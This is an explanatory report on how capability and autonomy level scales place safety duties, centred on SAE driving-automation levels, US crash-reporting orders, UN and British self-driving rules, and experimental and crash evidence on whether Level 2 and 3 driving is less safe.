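# Where capability level scales put safety: at the top level, at set thresholds or at every level

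## What is a capability level scale, and where can safety sit in it?

A capability level scale ranks machines by what they can do. The bottom level is usually for machines that leave everything to a person or are good at very little. The top level is for machines that need no help or outperform people, with a few numbered levels in between. Engineers rank cars, ships, farm machinery and surgical robots this way. Researchers have proposed similar levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and several AI companies sort their models into tiers by how dangerous their abilities are.

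People who write capability level scales, or rules based on them, put safety in different places. Some attach it only to the highest level. Others require new safeguards (measures that lower the chance or severity of harm, such as monitoring or limits on access) when a machine crosses a set threshold. Standards bodies, mainly in robotics, require protection for every machine according to its hazards. The choice matters most for machines in the middle of a scale, which can already do damage but may not have reached the level at which substantial safeguards are required.

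### Where level scales came from and what they are for

In 1958, after giving up on defining factory automation, James R. Bright sorted production technology into 17 levels, from hand labour to machines that anticipate what a job needs and adjust themselves. A more influential scale came from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limit of the depths they could survive, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed alone, so a person and a computer had to share the work. Sheridan and Verplank listed the ways to divide it in a table of ten levels, from the person doing everything at level 1 to the machine carrying out the whole task without help or direction at level 10. They meant the table as a survey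 of a designer's options, and thought the top of it was out of reach for the time being.

Most later scales kept a single ladder of levels. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, a proposed classification of AI systems, found one-number autonomy scales in the car, shipping, aerospace, defence, health, mining, rail and space industries, among others. All of them rank systems by independence from a human operator, but they define independence differently. Some define it as deciding and acting without intervention, others as needing a human only in emergencies, and others as running unattended for a long time. A few engineers used separate scales for different functions. Porter and colleagues recount that in 2000 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single number would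 not show that a machine does the first two alone but leaves the choice to a person.

The best-known modern scale is the six levels of driving automation. SAE International, an engineering association, defines them in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which gives several reasons for having levels. They are a shorthand that saves time, and they help lawmakers settle which systems a law covers. The levels seem to have served first as shorthand. The document, also called J3016, initially worked by giving engineers common terms, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a review of its first ten years. Companies also use levels as a roadmap, selling a product at one level while they develop the next.

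### Capability, autonomy, setting and risk

A level number often blends capability, autonomy, setting of use and risk, which are worth keeping separate. Capability is what a system can do, whatever anyone uses it for. Autonomy is how much it does without a human deciding or watching. The setting of use is where it works, on what task, with what tools and near whom. Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. A capability scale ranks capability and an autonomy scale ranks autonomy, but readers tend to take a level on either as a measure of risk.

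*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on AI programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web, treats autonomy as a design decision that does not follow from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unwatched in the background all day. The essay defines its five levels by the user's role, from operator at the bottom to observer at the top, and the same agent with the same tools could be at any of them.

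A system's level of autonomy also doesn't determine its risk. A driverless shuttle that moves slowly around a fenced campus is highly autonomous and not very dangerous. A car on cruise control at motorway speed has little autonomy, but it can kill several people if the driver stops paying attention for a second or two. Porter and colleagues warn that someone who classes a system as "just" Level 1 or 2 may conclude that the risk is low and overlook a changeable environment or a loosely specified design that makes the system hard to control.

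Capability and risk are more closely linked for some hazards than for others. An AI model with no useful information about making a pathogen cannot help anyone make one, so testing for that information is also, roughly, a test of the danger. The link is much looser for a moving machine, because its speed, its weight and the number of bystanders matter as much as its skill. This is probably part of why AI companies have favoured capability thresholds while robot engineers have started from hazards.

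### Three places to put a safety duty

Traffic law has everyday examples of safety rules that change at set thresholds and of rules that apply at every level. Under a typical graduated licence, a learner first drives with an experienced adult in the next seat, then without the adult but not late at night or with a carful of friends, and finally without those restrictions. A seat-belt law applies equally to learners and expert drivers.

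A threshold-triggered requirement is a safeguard that becomes compulsory when a system reaches a stated capability, much like a driving licence. However, the restrictions on a young driver are lifted with skill, because a better driver is normally safer. The requirements on a machine usually increase with capability, because a more capable machine may be able to do more harm even if it makes fewer mistakes.

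A cross-cutting requirement is a safety duty that applies at every capability level, though its strength may vary with the risk. Similarly, everyone in a car needs a restraint, but a toddler needs a child seat and an adult needs only a seat belt.

In terminal placement, a safety duty or a risk appears only at the highest level or levels of a scale. A country would be doing this if its only road-safety rule were a medical examination for coach drivers, who hold its top licence. Terminal placement is technically a threshold set as high as possible, but it deserves its own name because it leaves so little room for error. An authority that sets one of its four thresholds too high still has the other three, but if its only threshold is at the top and proves too high, no safety duty applies to any machine below it.

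A rulebook can apply some safeguards at every level and others only at certain levels, so it is useful to ask where each one sits. Traffic law, for example, requires seat belts for everyone, staged licensing for young drivers and medical checks for coach drivers. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, contains a table of automation levels, but it opens with minimum requirements for any automated system, including keeping the user informed of what the system is doing and reporting when it fails or degrades.

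### When a description turns into a rule

A scale can describe machines without imposing requirements on anyone. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a 2014 summary, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". The 2021 document "imposes no requirements", and SAE International adds that nobody should conclude from a feature's level that the feature is unsafe, or that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3. The September 2026 edition states that the document "is not a safety standard".

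The levels are also "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer normally chooses the number based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. This is fine for a vocabulary, but less so once officials rely on the number. In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation adopted the SAE levels in its policy on automated vehicles and, as Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported, made manufacturers responsible for determining their own level. The federal road-safety regulator would review the choice and advise the company if it disagreed. The policy was guidance, but it made a company's account of its own intentions the starting point for public oversight.

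Some US states went further and wrote the levels into legislation, but the British government was warier. Porter and colleagues quote a minister who told Parliament, during the debates on what became the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, that the levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards".

Using a scale's levels in regulation also gives companies a reason to care where the boundaries fall. Porter and colleagues note that carmakers have adopted terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get around regulatory uncertainty about Level 3, although SAE's definitions rule out fractional levels. The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. A Level 3 car has a human in reserve to take over, but a Level 3 ship, under one maritime scale, does not. If a legislator copied a rule for "Level 3 systems" from cars to ships, the rule would wrongly assume that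 a human was available to take over.

Lawmakers can still reasonably borrow SAE's levels. SAE intended them partly for defining the scope of laws, and lawmakers who invent their own categories may well do worse. Problems arise when lawmakers adopt a level number without adding either a test of whether it is correct or a duty that fits it.

### Four questions for any scale

Scales from different fields are hard to compare level by level. It is easier to put the same questions to each of them.

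1. **What is measured?** It may be performance on a test, the division of labour that a designer intended, or only the maker's description of the product. Tests have limits of their own: a model that fails one may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

2. **What is required at each level?** The answer may be nothing. Where there is a duty, it matters who bears it, and whether they must show evidence that the safeguard works or merely state that they have one.

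3. **Who must act when things go wrong?** Whatever brings a system to safety when it fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for is its fallback, and very often the fallback is a person. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The classic design leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are just the conditions that someone who spends the shift watching a machine run normally has practised least.

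4. **What applies just below a threshold?** Two systems on either side of a line may differ by a point on a test, or by a word in the manual. If the one above needs five safeguards and the one below needs none, a great deal hangs on where the line is and on who decides which side a system falls.

### What would count as a gap in the middle

Critics of level scales often say that the middle levels are under-protected. The claim is worth investigating only if evidence could disprove it. An intermediate-level gap is a range of levels where the risk has risen but the matching safeguard is either not yet required or depends on a human who cannot provide it.

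That can be made more exact. Take one hazard and one setting of use. Let *r*(*k*) be the residual risk at level *k*, the risk that remains once every safeguard required at that level is in place, and suppose that a further safeguard becomes compulsory at a higher level *t*. There is a gap at *k* if three things hold:

- *r*(*k*) is higher than the residual risk at the levels below it;
- *r*(*k*) is also higher than *r*(*t*), the risk that the same rules accept once the further safeguard is in force;
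- the further safeguard would bring *r*(*k*) down if someone applied it at level *k*.

Suppose that monitoring becomes compulsory at level 4, and that level 4 machines cause two serious accidents per million hours, as do level 1 machines. If level 3 machines cause six without monitoring and two with it, the threshold leaves a gap, because monitoring would prevent accidents at level 3 but isn't required there. There is no gap if they cause two without monitoring, even though they are just below the threshold. If they cause six with or without monitoring, level 3 has a safety problem that moving the monitoring threshold would not solve.

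The comparison with level *t* doesn't establish how much risk is tolerable, so someone still has to decide that. If the rules at level 4 are stricter than they need to be, a higher figure at level 3 shows that the rules are inconsistent, but not necessarily that level 3 is unacceptably dangerous. The figures also have to come from the same setting, or a middle-level machine will look safe only because its owners use it in easy places. For rare catastrophes, there may be no accidents to count. A clean record then proves little, and investigators have to rely on tests and estimates.

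When the safeguard is a person, researchers can test it more directly by giving people the same warning the real system would give, with the same amount of time to respond, and counting how many recover. If people recover as reliably as the rules assume, there is no gap of this kind.

Experimenters can also compare the middle arrangements on the scale with its ends. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 study, did this with a simulated control task. Performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. But when the computer took over choosing among the options, the operators had less work and understood the situation better, and performance improved slightly. A halfway arrangement can therefore be worse than the arrangements on either side of it, depending on which part of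 the job the machine takes over. The study measured task performance, not injuries, so it cannot show whether any real machine is under-protected.

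## Who is responsible for safety at each level of driving automation?

SAE's levels define how a person and a machine divide the work of driving, and therefore which of them must act when something goes wrong. SAE International wrote the 2021 edition of its definitions jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Regulators have used the levels selectively. US officials use them to decide which crashes a company must report. UN rules make some of the same distinctions but require more of the machine than SAE's definitions do. Britain has written its own legal test instead.

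### The driving task and its fallback

SAE International's definitions start from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination or route. SAE calls watching and reacting together "object and event detection and response". For example, a driver sees a child by the kerb, realises the child might run out and slows down.

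Every feature below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to work. These can include road type, weather, time of day, speed and traffic. One feature might work only in slow motorway traffic in fair weather, another only in daylight on a military base.

When something the feature needs breaks, or the car leaves the operational design domain, a person or the system has to provide the fallback. A person can do this by driving manually. The alternative is to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely. This can mean parking on the hard shoulder or stopping in the current lane.

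SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a machine may have the first without the second. If a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it can't handle, it signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, and she steers around the wreckage. If a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, it switches on its hazard lights, pulls over and calls for help, all without a human driver.

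### The six levels

The table sets out how SAE International divides these jobs while a feature is switched on.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who provides the fallback? | Must the system itself be able to reach a safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | No |
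| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver, although the system detects some hazards | Driver | No |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | No, although some systems can do so in some situations |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Yes, and it can drive wherever a typical driver could |

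The system takes over watching the road at Level 3 but doesn't take over the fallback until Level 4. The person in a Level 3 car therefore need not watch the road or supervise the system, but she must be "receptive", meaning able to turn her attention to a warning when it comes. SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without listening for one. The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks her to take over.

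Although SAE doesn't require her to monitor the car, she also has to respond to some failures that produce no warning, such as a burst tyre or broken suspension, because she can feel them through the car. In a Level 4 car she would be a passenger and could sleep.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 has needed repeated explanation. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) listed a clearer distinction between them first among that year's changes. A Level 3 feature may be able to pull over by itself when there is an empty shoulder beside the car, but it stays at Level 3 unless it can reach a safe state whenever it needs to. The car may also have what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, which stops it in its lane if the person never responds. SAE does not count this towards the level, because it treats the strategy as a function of the vehicle and not of the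 automated driving system. Two Level 3 cars could therefore respond very differently to an unconscious driver, and nobody could tell from the level what either would do.

A higher level isn't necessarily harder to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads must be much more capable. SAE International therefore asks people to state a feature's operational design domain along with its level.

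### What a level number leaves out

A feature's level records its maker's intention, so it doesn't change when the feature or the user performs badly. If a company tests a Level 4 prototype with an employee at the wheel who watches the road and intervenes, the prototype is still Level 4. If the person in a Level 3 car falls asleep, SAE International still classes her as the "fallback-ready user". This is consistent because the levels describe roles, but it means a correct Level 3 label is no evidence that anyone in the car could take over. SAE notes that systems for monitoring the user are most useful at Levels 2 and 3, but it doesn't require them there.

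The document is a taxonomy and sets no safety requirements, so a feature can conflict with it only by having the wrong label. SAE gives the example of a supposed Level 4 feature that is actually Level 3 because it occasionally relies on a remote human for its fallback.

The Automated Vehicle Research consortium, a group of carmakers working under the US Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, drew up safety principles for each level. SAE International credits the consortium's research among the work that shaped its own document, but limited that document to definitions.

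The SAE scale leaves out some familiar safety equipment, such as automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, because these features act only briefly and SAE counts a feature as driving automation only if it does part of the driving continuously. A car with excellent emergency braking but no driving automation is therefore Level 0. Makers can fit crash-avoidance features to a car at any level, and from Level 3 upwards avoiding crashes is part of the automated system's job. At Levels 0 to 2, buyers have to check separately whether the car will brake automatically for a pedestrian.

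### US crash reports

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021). The threshold for this requirement is Level 2, which is unusually low because the human is still fully responsible for watching the road at that level.

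NHTSA has amended the order three times. The 2023 version introduced a five-day deadline for reporting some less serious crashes and a new definition of when a system counts as "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third amendment, in April 2025, significantly eased some reporting duties but kept its basic structure, despite speculation that the new administration would repeal the order (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*).

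NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current crash-reporting rules. They cover crashes on public roads where the system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before, so a company must still report a crash if its feature switched off just before impact. At Level 2 and above, a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves hitting a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which the vehicle is towed away. Companies must also file monthly reports on many of those systems' minor crashes, such as those where they expect the damage to exceed $1,000.

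NHTSA justifies the extra duties by pointing out that an automated driving system does the whole driving task without the driver. One commenter wanted to drop Level 2 from the order. NHTSA refused, because reports on Level 2 crashes had already informed numerous investigations. Their use in investigations is a good reason to keep the threshold where it is, although it can't show whether Level 2 cars crash more often than others.

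The order also depends on companies classifying their systems correctly. NHTSA found that companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and it has been working with them to correct the records. Under the current order, a company that calls its automated driving system "Level 2" has to report fewer crashes.

NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early warning that helps it find defects. The agency's power to act on them comes from a general vehicle safety law that covers equipment at any level of automation. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, NHTSA planned to propose a rule in November 2025 to make the reporting duties permanent, before the order was due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026 it was still planning the rule and was seeking approval to continue collecting reports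 for another three years.

### UN rules on assistance and automation

The UN Economic Commission for Europe hosts a forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. A manufacturer can get a vehicle approved once under these rules and then sell it in many countries. Unlike the SAE document, the rules set requirements that a car must meet to be approved.

Regulation 171, which the forum adopted in 2024, covers Level 2 driver assistance. The driver remains responsible throughout, but the system must check whether the driver is still engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and stop the car if the driver never responds. Carmakers also must not mislead drivers about what a system can do. Tesla has renamed its "Full Self-Driving" feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, suggests that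 the new name and a second series of amendments to Regulation 171 could open the way to approval in the EU and Britain.

Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways and similar roads. The first version limited the system to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a takeover demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must slow the car to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

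Under both regulations, therefore, a Level 2 or 3 car must at least be able to stop if its driver passes out, although SAE's definitions do not require a system to reach a safe state by itself until Level 4. Stopping in a motorway lane is much safer than moving with nobody in control, but it is dangerous, so safety still depends heavily on the driver.

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, still in brackets, and shows that it covers vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries. The regulation applies to systems that perform the entire driving task, which would be Levels 3 to 5 in SAE's terms. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation's two main parts.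 The first is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. The second is a safety management system, the procedures a company uses to find and control risks.

A manufacturer also has to test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the chairs of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and this monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Such tests suit brakes better than a system that may face an unlimited variety of situations. But regulators then have to judge the quality of an argument, which is harder than checking a stopping distance.

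The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation at the same session, which countries can write into their own law. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed both texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. The British government expects the regulation on automated driving systems to come into force in early 2027.

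### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has no numbered levels. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if the maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Unlike SAE's levels, which depend only on the maker's intention, the test also requires that the vehicle can do this. The transport secretary decides whether it can, for particular places and circumstances.

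The line falls close to SAE's boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* advises that a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road should fail the test. Below the line, the driver remains responsible at all times. The act tries to stop drivers from trusting assistance features too much by making it an offence for businesses to market these features to drivers using terms reserved for authorised vehicles, or in a way that suggests drivers needn't pay attention.

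In Britain, every vehicle authorised as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation that answers for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle travels without a responsible person inside, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems. Otherwise, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that this person is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but must still arrange insurance and make sure that children wear seat belts. Users-in-charge must also stay awake and keep off their mobile phones. SAE would let someone using a Level 4 motorway feature sleep, but British law would not if the vehicle's authorisation required a user-in-charge.

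The act deals with handovers directly. If a vehicle may demand that its user-in-charge take over, ministers must set requirements designed to make sure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including disabled people;
- the person has enough time to prepare and take control;
- the vehicle goes on driving safely and legally in the meantime;
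- a further alert marks the end of that time;
- the vehicle copes safely if the person still hasn't taken over.

This doesn't specify how many seconds are enough, and the regulations that would settle such details are still to come. But the act at least requires the vehicle to be ready for a driver's failure to respond.

The act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on ten draft safety principles, proposes matching such drivers as the minimum. The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines that never tire. Industry respondents answered that nobody had defined a higher standard in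 a measurable way, and that a higher standard would not align with the emerging UN rules, which use nearly the same wording as the act.

The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures are available only after people have started using the vehicle. The draft principles instead describe behaviour that examiners can test before a vehicle goes on sale, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and keeping within the system's limits. The government is assuming that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a machine can make mistakes that no human would. The transport secretary will have to report every year on how authorised vehicles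 perform.

The draft principles leave out the handover to a user-in-charge, which the government intends to cover elsewhere in its rules. ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, called the draft a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government launched a pilot programme in May 2026, according to Future Transport-News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self driving vehicles* (2026). BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects ministers to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027. The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until the principles take effect, so no car in Britain has yet passed the self-driving test.

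## Are the middle levels of driving automation less safe?

At Levels 2 and 3, the machine does most or all of the driving, and a person is the safeguard. Critics say this safeguard fails because people with little to do stop paying attention. Experiments and crash investigations support them fairly strongly on Level 2. The evidence on Level 3 is more limited, but it suggests that safety depends mostly on how early the car warns the person and what it does if nobody responds.

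### Why a better machine can be harder to supervise

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has made the best-known case against the middle levels. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he imagines a car that can stop itself at stop signs. If it misses half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every one, but if it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready when it drives through the thousandth.

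Improving a car's automation can make the car and driver together less safe, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a car misses one stop sign in 10, and its wary driver catches all but one in 1,000 of those misses. Together they run one sign in 10,000. The car is then improved to miss only one sign in 1,000, but the driver relaxes and catches just half of the misses. Now they run one sign in 2,000, five times as many as before. A car that missed only one in 100,000 would be safer than either pair, even with nobody watching. Real cars will follow this pattern only if drivers' attention falls fast enough as reliability rises.

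Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017) reported that Ford had found its engineers routinely falling asleep while testing automated cars, and that alarms failed to keep them alert.

Watching the road may not be enough either. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 drivers supervise a very reliable system on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, which the system did nothing to avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit it while looking straight at it, so a camera that checked only where they were looking would not have detected a problem. Reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Those who crashed had all trusted the car highly,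 and said afterwards that they had expected it to act.

A more recent experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), tested 48 people in a simulator of ordinary town driving at 30 mph. Drivers mostly noticed hazards equally early whether they were steering or supervising, but supervisors reacted later. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, people driving manually reacted on average 0.58 seconds before the event became an actual hazard, and people supervising reacted 0.39 seconds after. The car travels about 13 metres between those two reaction times. These supervisors knew that the system couldn't respond to any hazard, and each drive lasted only about nine minutes, so people who have used a reliable system for months may well do worse.

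### Can people take over in ten seconds?

A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, but should get a warning before she has to take over. Researchers measure takeover time from the warning, or from the event if there is no warning, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators. The reported mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 papers. Ten seconds is well above that average, but the means for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A mean also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Takeover times typically have a long tail on the slow side, and Zhang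 and colleagues found that the spread grew with the mean.

Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People were also about a second faster the second time they took over, so experiments with repeated trials probably overstate how quickly drivers would respond on a real road after weeks without a warning. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time limit, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver. A fast takeover can also be unsafe, because drivers under pressure respond quickly but may brake or swerve dangerously.

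Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers, such as a planned motorway exit. Their 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper while a simulated car travelled at 70 mph. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Drivers took longer when reading, and their times varied more. Nobody had told them to hurry, so the slowest might have responded faster in an emergency.

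The most useful experiment for judging Level 3 repeated the obstacle test that many drivers supervising Level 2 systems had failed. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, told drivers they could read or use their phones while the car drove. A human driver hidden in the back seat was controlling it. After 30 minutes, the drivers received a request to take over, either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. All 33 avoided it.

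None of the 33 drivers who had been free to ignore the road crashed, compared with 28% of those who had been supervising. They apparently did better because the warning made it clear that they had to act. The sample was small, though, and a true crash rate of up to about 9% would still be compatible with the result. The experimenters also knew exactly when the obstacle was coming, whereas a real Level 3 system has to detect that it is about to need help.

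Three of the drivers with the 18-second warning took ten seconds or more to switch the automation off. Two fumbled the buttons, and the third had her feet up on the seat and was busy with a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, with the 9-second warning. The average driver in this experiment needed about five seconds, so the ten seconds in the UN rules for automated lane keeping would have been enough for that driver but not for everyone.

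A longer fixed warning has drawbacks too. Experimenters have recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds, but Liang and colleagues found that drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, so that someone holding a phone gets more time than someone already looking ahead. This depends on the car predicting the driver's response correctly, and it can't give the driver more time when a hazard appears suddenly.

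For that reason, what the car does after the warning matters as much as how long the warning lasts. Human-factors critics of Level 3 have shown this with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the driver responds in time, *a* the benefit if she does, *b* the benefit if the car then brings itself to safety as best it can, and *c* the cost if nobody is in control. The expected values of two designs are:

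- if the car switches itself off when time runs out: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- if it keeps control until she responds: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The second design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever there is any chance that she won't respond, as long as an attempted stop is better than a car with no driver. The critics concluded that SAE's 2016 definitions were missing a level between 3 and 4, where the car requests help but can attempt to stop on its own if none comes. SAE's 2014 edition had included such a level, and the UN rules now require much the same behaviour.

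### Level 2 crashes and investigations

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and gave them new software with more warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that people could use so freely. Because crashes had continued after the recall, it opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. In October 2025 it began another, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes.

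Ford has had this problem as well as Tesla. The Auto Wire (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. The board found that in both crashes the driver was looking away from the road and the car's safeguards didn't intervene soon enough. It also noted that no federal rule requires carmakers to record detailed data about these systems during a crash.

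In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they kept drivers involved. It rated 11 poor, two marginal, one (from Lexus) acceptable and none good. To do well, a system had to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, give escalating alerts and not work if the driver's seat belt was unfastened, among other things. Existing technology made all of this possible, so the poor ratings reflect carmakers' design choices.

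These investigations show how Level 2 fails, but not whether it makes driving more dangerous overall. The institute and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied insurance claims and crash records for Nissan and BMW cars. In July 2024 they reported little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by separate features such as automatic emergency braking. That isn't evidence of harm either. The most cautious reading is that Level 2 is a convenience that has not been shown to improve safety, and that better monitoring might reduce the deaths from its known way of failing.

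NHTSA's crash reports can't show whether the middle levels are less safe, because they don't include the number of miles driven with each system on. A fair comparison would also need to match those miles by road type and conditions, because drivers tend to use Level 2 on motorways, where there are relatively few crashes per mile, and take over when conditions get difficult.

Courts and officials have become less willing to blame only the driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and his car ran through a junction and killed a young woman. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. In December 2025 a California administrative judge ruled that Tesla had misled customers in its marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

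### Are driverless cars safer?

If the human supervisor is the weak point, removing her might make driving safer. The best data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its researchers compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025, they had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo was reporting 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

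Those results are impressive, but they compare Level 4 with ordinary drivers and say little about Level 2. Several differences get in the way of a direct comparison:

- **Roads and speeds.** Most of Waymo's miles were on city streets in places with mild weather, while people use Level 2 mainly on motorways.
- **Reporting.** Waymo has to report very minor collisions that human drivers often don't, which makes its total crash count look worse. Comparisons of serious crashes suffer less from this.
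- **Vehicles.** Waymo's cars are new and professionally maintained, whereas the average American car is over 12 years old.

Vehicle age probably explains only a small part of the difference. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Even compared with recent human-driven models, Waymo's cars led to 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Deaths are much harder to judge because the US has roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles before its fatal crash rate is reliable.

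Level 4 does not guarantee a safe fallback either. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Pulling over is usually the right response to a crash, but here it caused further injury.

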